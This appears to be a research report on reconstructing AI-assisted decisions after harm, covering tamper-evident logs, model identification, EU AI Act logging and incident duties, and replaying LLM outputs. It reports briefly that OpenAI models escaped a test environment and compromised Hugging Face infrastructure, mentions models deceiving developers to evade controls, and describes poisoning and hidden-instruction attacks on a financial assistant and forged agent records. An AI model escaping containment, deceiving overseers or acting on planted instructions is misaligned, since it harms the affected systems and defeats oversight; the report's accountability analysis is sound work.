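| Entry | Contents | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15:10: model receives lactate of 0.44 | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 15:11: screen shows score of 12, green | a41c | 7be9 |
| 3 | 15:26: doctor signs discharge | 7be9 | 03d2 |

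Suppose someone changes the 12 in entry 2 to 71, to shift the blame to the doctor. The altered entry's hash is, say, c5f0 instead of 7be9. The forger can write c5f0 into entry 2, but entry 3 still stores 7be9, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. To hide the change, the forger would have to recompute entry 3 and every entry after it.

Someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute the later hashes, and the new chain will be valid. The remedy is to give an outsider a copy of the latest hash at regular intervals. Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the hashes of 100 events into one and publish it on a public blockchain, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. In their tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering without a false alarm. Without an outside copy, a forger can also cut entries off the end, since the remaining entries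 still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that view a user's screen, acknowledges that its own log check accepts a shortened list of events and even an empty one.

An intact hash chain does not prove that the entries were true when the software wrote them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding tool. They altered its harness, the program that runs the agent and writes its record, so that it left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a made-up sentence in 14 others. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

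Unaltered software also leaves gaps in its records. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar omission occurred in 19 of 28 runs with one model, yet the records looked complete. Such gaps were less common elsewhere. Of 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

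Dai and colleagues found that careful reading often misses alterations to an AI agent's records. They made one change to each of 115 records kept by the harness, the software that runs the agent, and asked three AI models whether anyone had altered them. Two of the models noticed about half of the alterations. The third noticed 85% but also flagged 42% of the untouched records. Panels of human readers noticed 37%. Comparing the harness's record with a second one kept by separate software outside the harness worked much better. On a later set of runs, this comparison revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

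In an example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), an agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao proves that if the party under audit writes the only record, no signature or hash chain can establish that every action followed the rules, because an unrecorded breach would leave the record unchanged. Disproving that claim is easier, since one email from the agent is enough if a complete log of approvals shows no approval for it. If the log has a gap, the email may have been approved and the record of the approval lost.

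In the sepsis case, the laboratory's own record of 4.0 is the second record. An investigator who had only the program's log would find 0.44 in an intact chain.

### Identifying the model

The model name in a log may not identify the model that answered. Some names are aliases for whichever version the provider currently recommends, while a pinned name refers to one fixed version. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the model behind the alias deepseek-chat changed across ten documented releases in 19 months. All nine providers in their study offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a list of which version each alias stood for.

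A deployer should therefore request a pinned version and log the model name returned with each response. Even then, the provider can change the safety filters, hidden instructions or numerical precision around a fixed model. Abraham and Bucknall call undisclosed changes of this kind silent updates. None of the nine providers studied gave outsiders a way to verify that the model behind a name was the one in its published safety tests. The study relied on public documents and ordinary access, so providers may keep better records internally. Better public identification is possible, since the hosting company Replicate names each version by a hash of its contents, which lets a user confirm later that the version is identical.

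Providers also retire models, which limits how long an investigator can rerun a case. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until September.

Outsiders can detect some unannounced updates by testing. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches a model, every hour for more than four months. They sent a minimal prompt and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first words of its reply. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages and looked for shifts too large to be chance. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at one hosting company, Fireworks, and 11 across 71 at another, Chutes. The test costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint.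 But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a popular gateway, returned the probabilities the test requires, and the test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for a stronger safeguard, model version attestation. They define it as a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the model version, configuration, document store and serving conditions that produced it. The most developed technology for this is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. It can sign a statement of which code it is running, and even the machine's operator cannot read its contents.

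*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) specifies a certificate for each response. The certificate contains the time, hashes of the question, the answer and the model's weights, and details of the device and software. An auditor first checks that a genuine security chip signed the certificate and that the machine was running approved software. The auditor then compares the hash of the weights with the one the provider published, and the hash of the answer with the disputed text. The certificate has no separate field for the state of the document store, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun's definition includes. *Attestable Audits* (2025) adds the model's result in a safety test, so that a user can confirm that the model that answered is the one that was tested.

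*Beyond Training* rates this kind of attestation as near-term, meaning providers could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it. Google and Amazon already sell the secure hardware but do not offer it through their language model services, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not document an equivalent. Anyone relying on the evidence would also have to trust the hardware vendor, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out. A certificate that identifies the model can't show whether the input was right or what appeared on the user's screen.

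### Flight recorders, standards and drills

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued for an "ethical black box", a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight data recorder. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft open standard. The box, which can be a device or software, securely records the robot's sensor data, control decisions and motor actions. Investigators could then use these records to study accidents and near misses. However, if the robot relied on a language model in a remote data centre, its box could record the requests and replies but not the model's internal state.

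For language models, the closest thing to a common format is *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its own activity. The conventions give fixed names to the model requested, the model that responded, the temperature, the seed and the length of the text. The prompt, the system instructions and the output are recorded only if the company opts in, and the conventions warn that they may contain sensitive information. A company that keeps the defaults may therefore know which model responded and how long the reply was, but not what the prompt or the reply said. The conventions are also unfinished, with no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026).

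Formal standards are further along. Zhao reports that the ISO/IEC draft reached the final-draft stage in August 2026. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, describes a companion European draft, EN 18229-1, that covers logging for both providers and deployers and is meant to support the EU AI Act.

A company can follow a standard and still fail to produce one usable case file. Kostakis Bouzoukas's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, in The Regulatory Review, proposes a regular exercise in which staff from several departments reconstruct one recent decision within a set time, perhaps 72 hours to start. The case file must contain the timestamped events from input to final action, including human edits, and the model, instructions and settings in force. It must also identify the main sources behind the output, the person responsible for review, the checks they made and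 any later changes. An independent reviewer should be able to follow the file from start to finish.

Bouzoukas gives the example of a firm that uses AI to prioritise customer complaints. When a reviewer asks why one complaint got low priority, the firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but not the record that connects the complaint, the system's output, any human review and the final routing. Bouzoukas treats a failed drill as a sign of a gap to repair, not as proof of wrongdoing. Regulators could run the same drill and choose the case themselves, so that the company can't pick an easy one. Bouzoukas reports no results from actual drills, but a drill costs little and tests whether a firm can produce the records an investigation will need.

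### What recording costs

Tamper protection adds little time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system adds about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, so a company that logs a million events a day would need about 187 gigabytes a year for this protection. Long prompts, retrieved documents and medical images can take far more space. Storing a document's hash instead of a copy saves space, but the hash is of little use unless someone keeps the document elsewhere.

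Privacy is a harder problem, because a record that can reconstruct a medical decision contains the patient's medical data. Deleting an entry to protect the patient would break a simple hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the contents separately and chaining only their hashes. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted contents, but an auditor can still verify the chain and confirm that a decision was made and what its outcome was. Unless the designer mixes a secret random value into each hash, anyone can still recover a short value such as a date of birth by hashing every possible date and comparing. Erasing the contents also makes the decision impossible to explain, so the retention period should be longer than the harm usually takes to come to light.

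Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as prompts and documents. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the rest. This works only while the company and the auditor cooperate, because a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read every event in it. Attestation can protect the model too, because a hash identifies the weights without revealing them.

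Even a complete log of events does not explain why they happened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log an agent's reasoning traces, including the plans it rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out because it varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and providers may forbid customers to log it. Where the deployer is allowed to keep the reasoning text, it can suggest causes to test, although it may not describe what actually produced the output. Similarly, Zhao points out that records of human approval can show that someone confirmed an action, but not what that person understood.

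## What records and reports does the law require?

The EU's AI Act sets record-keeping and reporting duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III to the Act, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, assessing creditworthiness or deciding claims for public benefits. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. Vehicles, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery fall under their own product laws instead, so the Act's logging and reporting articles do not apply directly to AI systems in them.

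The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. This exclusion is in Article 2(3), as printed in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the latest amendments marked. The Act therefore does not require a system that selects targets for an army to keep logs. If a police force later used the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the exclusion would no longer apply.

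### Automatic logging

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to at least one of three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may be dangerous or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. None of these purposes mentions the person affected by a decision. For most systems, Article 12 does not list any specific items that the log must contain, so a provider could argue that recording errors, alerts and restarts is enough, without the inputs and outputs of each case.

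Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a watchlist. The log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Under Article 14(5), at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

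Suppose such a system mistakes a man at a railway station for a wanted person and the police detain him. The log would contain the camera image that produced the match and the names of the officers who confirmed it. It would not have to contain the similarity score, the threshold for a match or the model version, so an investigator might not be able to tell whether the score only just passed the threshold. If the system failed to recognise a missing child on the same camera, the log would not have to contain the child's image, because the legal minimum covers only inputs that led to a match.

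### How long the logs must last

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law can change the period, and data protection law may require earlier deletion. Article 12 requires a system to be able to log events throughout its "lifetime", which Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, reads as lasting until the deployer retires the system, even if the deployer changes suppliers or moves its database. But the system can still delete each entry after six months.

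Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, which describes the system, for ten years. The minimum period for keeping the record of what the system did in a particular case is only six months.

The law requires deployers to keep logs only when those logs are "under their control." If a hospital or employer uses a system that runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold all the logs. The deployer should then use its contract to secure copies, because an investigator will usually ask the deployer first.

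### When each duty applies

Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of them when it entered into force on 27 July.

| Duty | Annex III uses | AI in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) and retention (Articles 19 and 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
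| Serious incident reports (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | Does not apply |

The start dates for Articles 73 and 86 are uncertain. Neither is in the sections that the Omnibus postponed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology law, gives the same date for AI in regulated products. But the Omnibus did postpone Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. A provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies, so it has nothing to report before then. A regulator could reply that the legislators postponed three sections of one chapter and deliberately left the other duties alone. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, a cautious provider would report.

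The Omnibus also exempts many older systems. Under Article 111, a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date in 2027 or 2028 is covered by the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that lawfully sold one unit before that date can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But a private employer could use an unchanged recruitment tool from 2027 indefinitely without the logs that Article 12 requires.

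### Serious incident reports

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale, in the country where it occurred. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
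- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Act also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Event | Latest date for the report |
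|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement (a breach that harms people's shared interests in several EU countries) | 2 days |

After a death, suspicion of a causal link to the AI system is enough to require a report. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately. Otherwise, the provider may never learn what happened to the person concerned.

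For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting system for injuries. The sepsis patient's month in intensive care would count as serious harm to health, but if the program is a medical device, the provider would report it under device law.

### What "directly or indirectly" demands

The Act alone does not make clear how close the link between an output and a harm must be. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that the definition of a serious incident is vague. The Commission was due to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). That draft is the latest version.

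The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) adopts a but-for test, under which an incident or malfunction caused the harm if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it. The provider does not have to be certain of this, because a probable link is enough. An incident can also cause harm through a person's decision. In one of the draft's examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.

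The provider has at most 15 days to estimate what a doctor or loan officer would have done without the AI system's output. It may not have access to that person or to the deployer's records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect even the deployer's findings to be probabilistic, although the deployer can read its own logs. The Act allows providers to handle this uncertainty by reporting early and correcting the report later.

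The draft limits the duty to report in two ways. It excludes harm that results from a user's unexpected error or from use that the provider could not reasonably foresee. It also covers breaches of fundamental rights only if they interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale", as when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity. The Commission reasons that regulators would otherwise receive many reports that require no action.

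The second limit is hard to reconcile with another of the draft's examples of indirect harm, in which a lender refuses one person a loan because a credit scoring system wrongly marked them as unreliable. Such a refusal normally causes no death, property damage or disruption of infrastructure, so it could be reportable only as a breach of fundamental rights, and a single case would not be on a large scale. The final guidance will have to resolve this conflict if it is to help providers of ordinary decision tools.

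The draft also lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents or malfunctions, and it does not require the system's error rate to exceed its specification. A single missed bleed on a brain scan can therefore be reportable if it led to harm, and the provider does not have to test hundreds of scans first.

### Preserving the system after an incident

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before it informs the authorities, it must not alter the system while investigating in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule prevents a provider from deliberately or accidentally destroying evidence by repairing the system.

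The European Commission proposes reading "altering" broadly, to include software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, overwriting training data, switching off monitoring tools, and changing log files. An engineer who finds a fault in the code on the night of the incident can still correct it, but the provider must tell the authority first. Article 73 does not require the provider to wait for permission. It also does not expressly require the provider to keep a copy of the old version, although without one the authority could not rerun the case on the system that failed.

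The rule also applies only to the provider. A deployer that changes a threshold or reloads its document store after an incident does not breach Article 73, even if the change makes the output impossible to reproduce.

Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one for similar incidents in future.

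### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the role the AI system played and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that the deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

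Article 86 gives a right to an account of the decision, which may explain little about why the model produced its output. A lender could say that a credit score was one of three factors and that a low income was decisive, without identifying which inputs lowered the score. Article 86 does not give the person a copy of the log or set a deadline for the reply, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately lets people request their personal data and, for some fully automated decisions, meaningful information about the logic involved.

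### The unfinished logging standards

The legislators left the details of Article 12 to technical standards, which were late. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the main international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was still unfinished on 5 June 2026. National standards bodies vote on the final draft before publication. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, gives the standard a 2026 number but offers only the 2025 draft for sale. The European version is listed for publication on 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first logging duties apply.

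Its European companion, EN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, sent the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), to their members for comment in May 2026. According to VDE, it includes rules on choosing which events to log and on what the instructions for use must explain about logging. If it becomes a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it can presume that it complies with the parts of the Act the standard covers. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to record-keeping.

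### How trading law specifies a record

EU financial law imposes a much more detailed logging duty. MiFID II, the directive that has governed securities trading since 2018, and the regulations under it require firms that use high-frequency trading algorithms to record every order in a set format. The record includes the time, instrument, price, quantity, any change or cancellation, and a code for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. Firms must keep these records for five years.

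The regulations also require a high-frequency trader's clock to stay within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time and its timestamps to be precise to one microsecond. Regulators need this precision to put orders from different firms in sequence. For example, they may need to check whether one firm placed large orders to move a price and cancelled them just before another order went through. Under the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, developers only have to justify the precision they choose.

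Trading firms must also record each material change to their algorithmic trading software, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. An investigator can therefore find out which version of an algorithm was running when it placed an order. Article 12 of the AI Act has no equivalent list of details to record about software changes, although a provider may record versions to meet the article's general purposes.

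Detailed records are easier to require in trading because every order has the same few elements, whereas the AI Act covers exam scoring, gas networks and asylum claims, which have little in common. Trading records also show only which algorithm placed an order, not why. Still, the trading rules weaken the argument that detailed rules are impossible for automated decisions. Benefit claims and loan applications are also fairly uniform, and a law could require an agency to record the inputs, score, threshold, system version and final decision for each one.

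### Frontier AI laws in the United States

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three US states have since passed laws for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law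 defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. In some circumstances, it also covers a model's deception of its developer to evade controls, even if nobody is hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and will require independent audits from 2028.

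These laws would rarely help someone harmed by an ordinary decision tool. Training a sepsis or benefit score on a few hundred thousand records takes a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations, so its developer has no duty to report. Even if a bank's mortgage chatbot runs on a frontier model, bad advice to one customer, or to thousands, is not a critical safety incident. The laws also put the duty on the model's developer, so a bank or hospital that only uses the model has nothing to report under them.

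### A refused benefit claim, eight months later

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives an application for public benefits as an example of a decision that may be hard to assess because nobody can find out why the AI system reached its result. Suppose a city refuses a man's claim for housing benefit on 10 January 2028, after an AI system scores the claim as probably ineligible and a caseworker signs the refusal. The man contests it on 10 September. The system first went on the market in late December 2027, so the logging duties apply to it.

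| Record | Usual holder | Would it still exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim form, refusal letter and caseworker's notes | City | Probably, under the city's own filing rules |
| Inputs the system received and the score it gave | City or provider | Perhaps not: the six-month minimum ended on 10 July, and the log may never have included them |
| Model version and threshold on 10 January | City or provider | Only if a surviving record links them to that date |
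| Technical documentation and test results | Provider | Yes, for ten years |
| What the caseworker saw on the screen | City | Only if the city or provider chose to record and keep it |

The claimant can ask the city for an explanation under Article 86. If the log is gone, the city can describe how the system normally works and what the caseworker wrote, but may not be able to establish which income figure the system used. He can also request his personal data under the GDPR, including the score if the city still has it. The AI Act does not entitle him to the provider's documentation or test results.

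Regulators can demand more. The market surveillance authority can obtain the provider's documentation and any logs the provider still controls, and the claimant can complain to that authority. Under the amended Article 77, a body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can request documents through the same authority. If the provider had built the system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would generally supervise the system instead, and could order the provider to keep data and explain how the system works. The AI Office can act for up to five years after an infringement, but an order in September could not recover a log the provider deleted in July.

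The claimant could argue that the city should have kept the log longer. Articles 19 and 26 require logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", of at least six months. If people can challenge benefit decisions after eight months, six months is hard to call appropriate for a system that helps to make those decisions. But the Act does not link the period to the time limits for appeals, so the claimant would probably make this argument only after the city has deleted the log.

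Article 73 is unlikely to have preserved anything either. Under the draft guidance, the provider would not have to report one wrong refusal, because it is not a large-scale breach. If the system had wrongly refused thousands of people from one neighbourhood, the provider might have had to report it, but only after somebody noticed the pattern in records of many claims. If the city had bought a system that was on sale before 2 December 2027 and had not changed significantly since, neither the city nor the provider would have to comply with the logging rules until August 2030.

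### Are the duties too vague or too costly?

The benefit case supports the complaint that Article 12 is too vague, since the city could follow it and still be unable to reconstruct the decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* adds that logs usually record inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, but many failures come from how people and systems work together, for example when nobody is sure who should check an output. The paper argues that such logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 where people and AI share high-risk work. This is a demanding reading, since the article never mentions the user's response outside biometrics, but an investigator would need the evidence it calls for to determine whether the caseworker relied on the score.

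The Act sets a basic minimum for what biometric systems must record, but uses only general wording for other systems that decide about individuals. A more detailed list would soon be out of date. One written for scoring models in 2020 would have left out prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls. Standards bodies can revise a technical standard more easily than legislators can amend an act, which is a good reason to leave the details to them, but it doesn't explain why the Act has no basic minimum for these other systems.

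The European Parliament and Council accepted the complaint about cost when they postponed the duties. They concluded that delays in issuing standards and setting up national regulators had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the original date could significantly increase costs. The Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized companies, and some larger ones, use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

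Storage is a small part of the cost of keeping a scoring system's records. If a city decides 100,000 claims a year and each record takes 50 kilobytes, five years of records would fill 25 gigabytes, less than an ordinary phone can hold. The larger costs are paying engineers to connect the system's log to the caseworker's software, securing the records, and paying staff to answer requests. A small provider with three customers has to spread the engineering cost over those three. Keeping five years of data on poor people's incomes and households also creates a privacy risk.

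Vague duties add to these costs. A provider that does not know what a regulator will accept has to pay lawyers to interpret Article 12, then either record too much or risk having to rebuild the log later. A short mandatory list of what to record for benefit and credit decisions would cost something to implement, but a provider could build the log once and know that it was enough.

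## Why did the model produce that output?

A complete log records an AI system's input and output, but an investigator still has to work out why the input led to the output. How much they can learn depends first on which parts of the system they can access.

### Three levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. White-box access covers the model's weights, training data and development history. Grey-box access covers the logs, instructions, stored documents and records of actions in the system around the model. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and response times. Access is often patchier in practice, and an investigator may have the logs but not the instructions, or the weights but not the training data.

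In one hypothetical case, a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the examples used to fine-tune the model, corrupted one of its stored documents, or hidden instructions in a client's message. A model update or a weakness in the checks on transactions could also be responsible. Investigators also have to consider that nobody attacked the system, and that a model working as built produced the harmful output.

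The provider, which has white-box access, traces the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples with high confidence. The advisory firm compares its prompts, documents, tool records and policy logs. It finds that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the transaction checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator builds a surrogate model that imitates the assistant and uses it to show that the steering was systematic. But the regulator can't tell whether the cause lay in the model or its inputs, so its confidence is low.

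In its incident report, the firm then grades each claim separately, which helps readers see which claims depend on the provider's word. The provider has the best evidence and often the most to lose, so a finding that clears the provider needs more outside checking than one that blames it.

### Replaying the case

An investigator with good logs can usually attempt a replay, which means running the recorded input through the same system again to see whether the output recurs. For a system like the mortgage chatbot described earlier, the steps are:

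1. Copy the system into a test environment and replace its tools with dummies, so that a replayed agent can't send a payment twice.
2. Load the model version, settings and instructions from the log.
3. Supply the documents that the system retrieved at the time, instead of letting it search again.
4. Enter the input exactly as the system received it, including any typing errors.
5. Decide what will count as a recurrence before looking at any results.
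6. Run the case, compare the result with the record, and repeat.

One run is normally enough for the sepsis score because the model is a fixed function, so the same measurements should give 12 every time. If the replay gives 47, some part of the record is wrong or missing. For example, the log may hold the value the laboratory sent instead of the one the model received.

If the output recurs, the investigator can use the reproduced failure to test possible causes. The recurrence alone doesn't identify the cause.

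Long conversations with a hosted model are harder to restore. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), developers can now store a conversation on Anthropic's servers and send only the new messages, but the servers delete the thread within an hour of its last use. A deployer that keeps no copy will have nothing to replay. The reasoning that Claude Sonnet 5.5 produces between messages also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. If an outside investigator sends that reasoning from another account, the service drops it and answers anyway, so the replay appears to succeed even though the model received less than it did the first time.

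### Why the same input gives different outputs

Language models often fail to repeat themselves. The most familiar reason is sampling. The model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a raw score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. It then picks a token at random with those probabilities. If only two words are possible and their scores differ by 1, the likelier word has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and an 81% chance at the mortgage chatbot's 0.7. As the temperature approaches 0, that chance approaches 100%. A recorded seed lets the software repeat the same random picks.

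A model's output can vary even at a temperature of 0, when it should always be the same. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 responses placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

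A model can give different answers to the same prompt because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds up the numbers for each request. When two candidates for the next word have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that word.

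A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt because the number of other people using the server varies, which changes the batch in which the prompt is processed. Thinking Machines Lab showed that, in the ordinary running of a language model, an identical batch gives identical results every time. This rules out the explanation many engineers had given, that the chip's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. A customer's own log wouldn't show how many other people were using the server, so an investigator can't restore that information.

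The other two causes are changes to the system after the incident. If the mortgage chatbot searches its store again, it finds version 8 of the product sheet instead of version 7. The provider may also have replaced the model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announced on 24 November that the name chat-latest pointed to a new model and that the company would keep updating it regularly.

Providers give some help with repeatability. OpenAI introduced a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when the company alters how its servers are configured. With the same seed, settings and fingerprint, outputs would "mostly be identical". Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, warns that some variation is not uncommon even then. Other models offer less control. On Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, a request that sets the temperature can return an error,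 so an investigator may be unable to reduce the randomness.

Investigators also have limited time to replay a case. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model, but preview models may get only two weeks. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026. If it contributes to a harmful decision in the first week of December, investigators will have only days to replay the case on the public service. Some customers may be able to keep a model longer by buying dedicated capacity. OpenAI has also scheduled the removal of the prompts it stores for customers for 30 November 2026, so a company that keeps its instructions only there needs to copy them before then.

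### Repeatable servers

Thinking Machines Lab removed the batching problem by rewriting the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical, but the new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

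Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, soon added modes of this kind, and vLLM's version now runs on Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that in early use, one request for repeatable output slowed the whole batch, including other customers' requests, by 56%. It suggests that this may be why operators used such modes mostly for debugging and verification.

Deterministic modes also don't work equally well for every model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, varied the batch, how the server split a long prompt, whether it read text in one pass or generated it token by token, and whether it reused earlier calculations. They then compared the raw scores bit by bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons of every kind, and neither vLLM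 configuration matched in any of 90 comparisons when only the splitting of the prompt changed. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the words, but an investigator can't assume that a mode called deterministic is deterministic for the model in question. Their own engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, though it ran more slowly than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

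Making a model's output repeatable now slows it only slightly, at least in tests. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a change in server load alone altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics questions. Their system fixes the few settings that depend on the batch and leaves the fast calculations in place. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the serving programs' built-in repeatable modes.

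These modes help an investigation only if the deployer switched one on before the incident. Switching one on afterwards produces a single stable answer, which may not be the one the customer received. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can also give the same wrong answer every time.

### What repeated runs can establish

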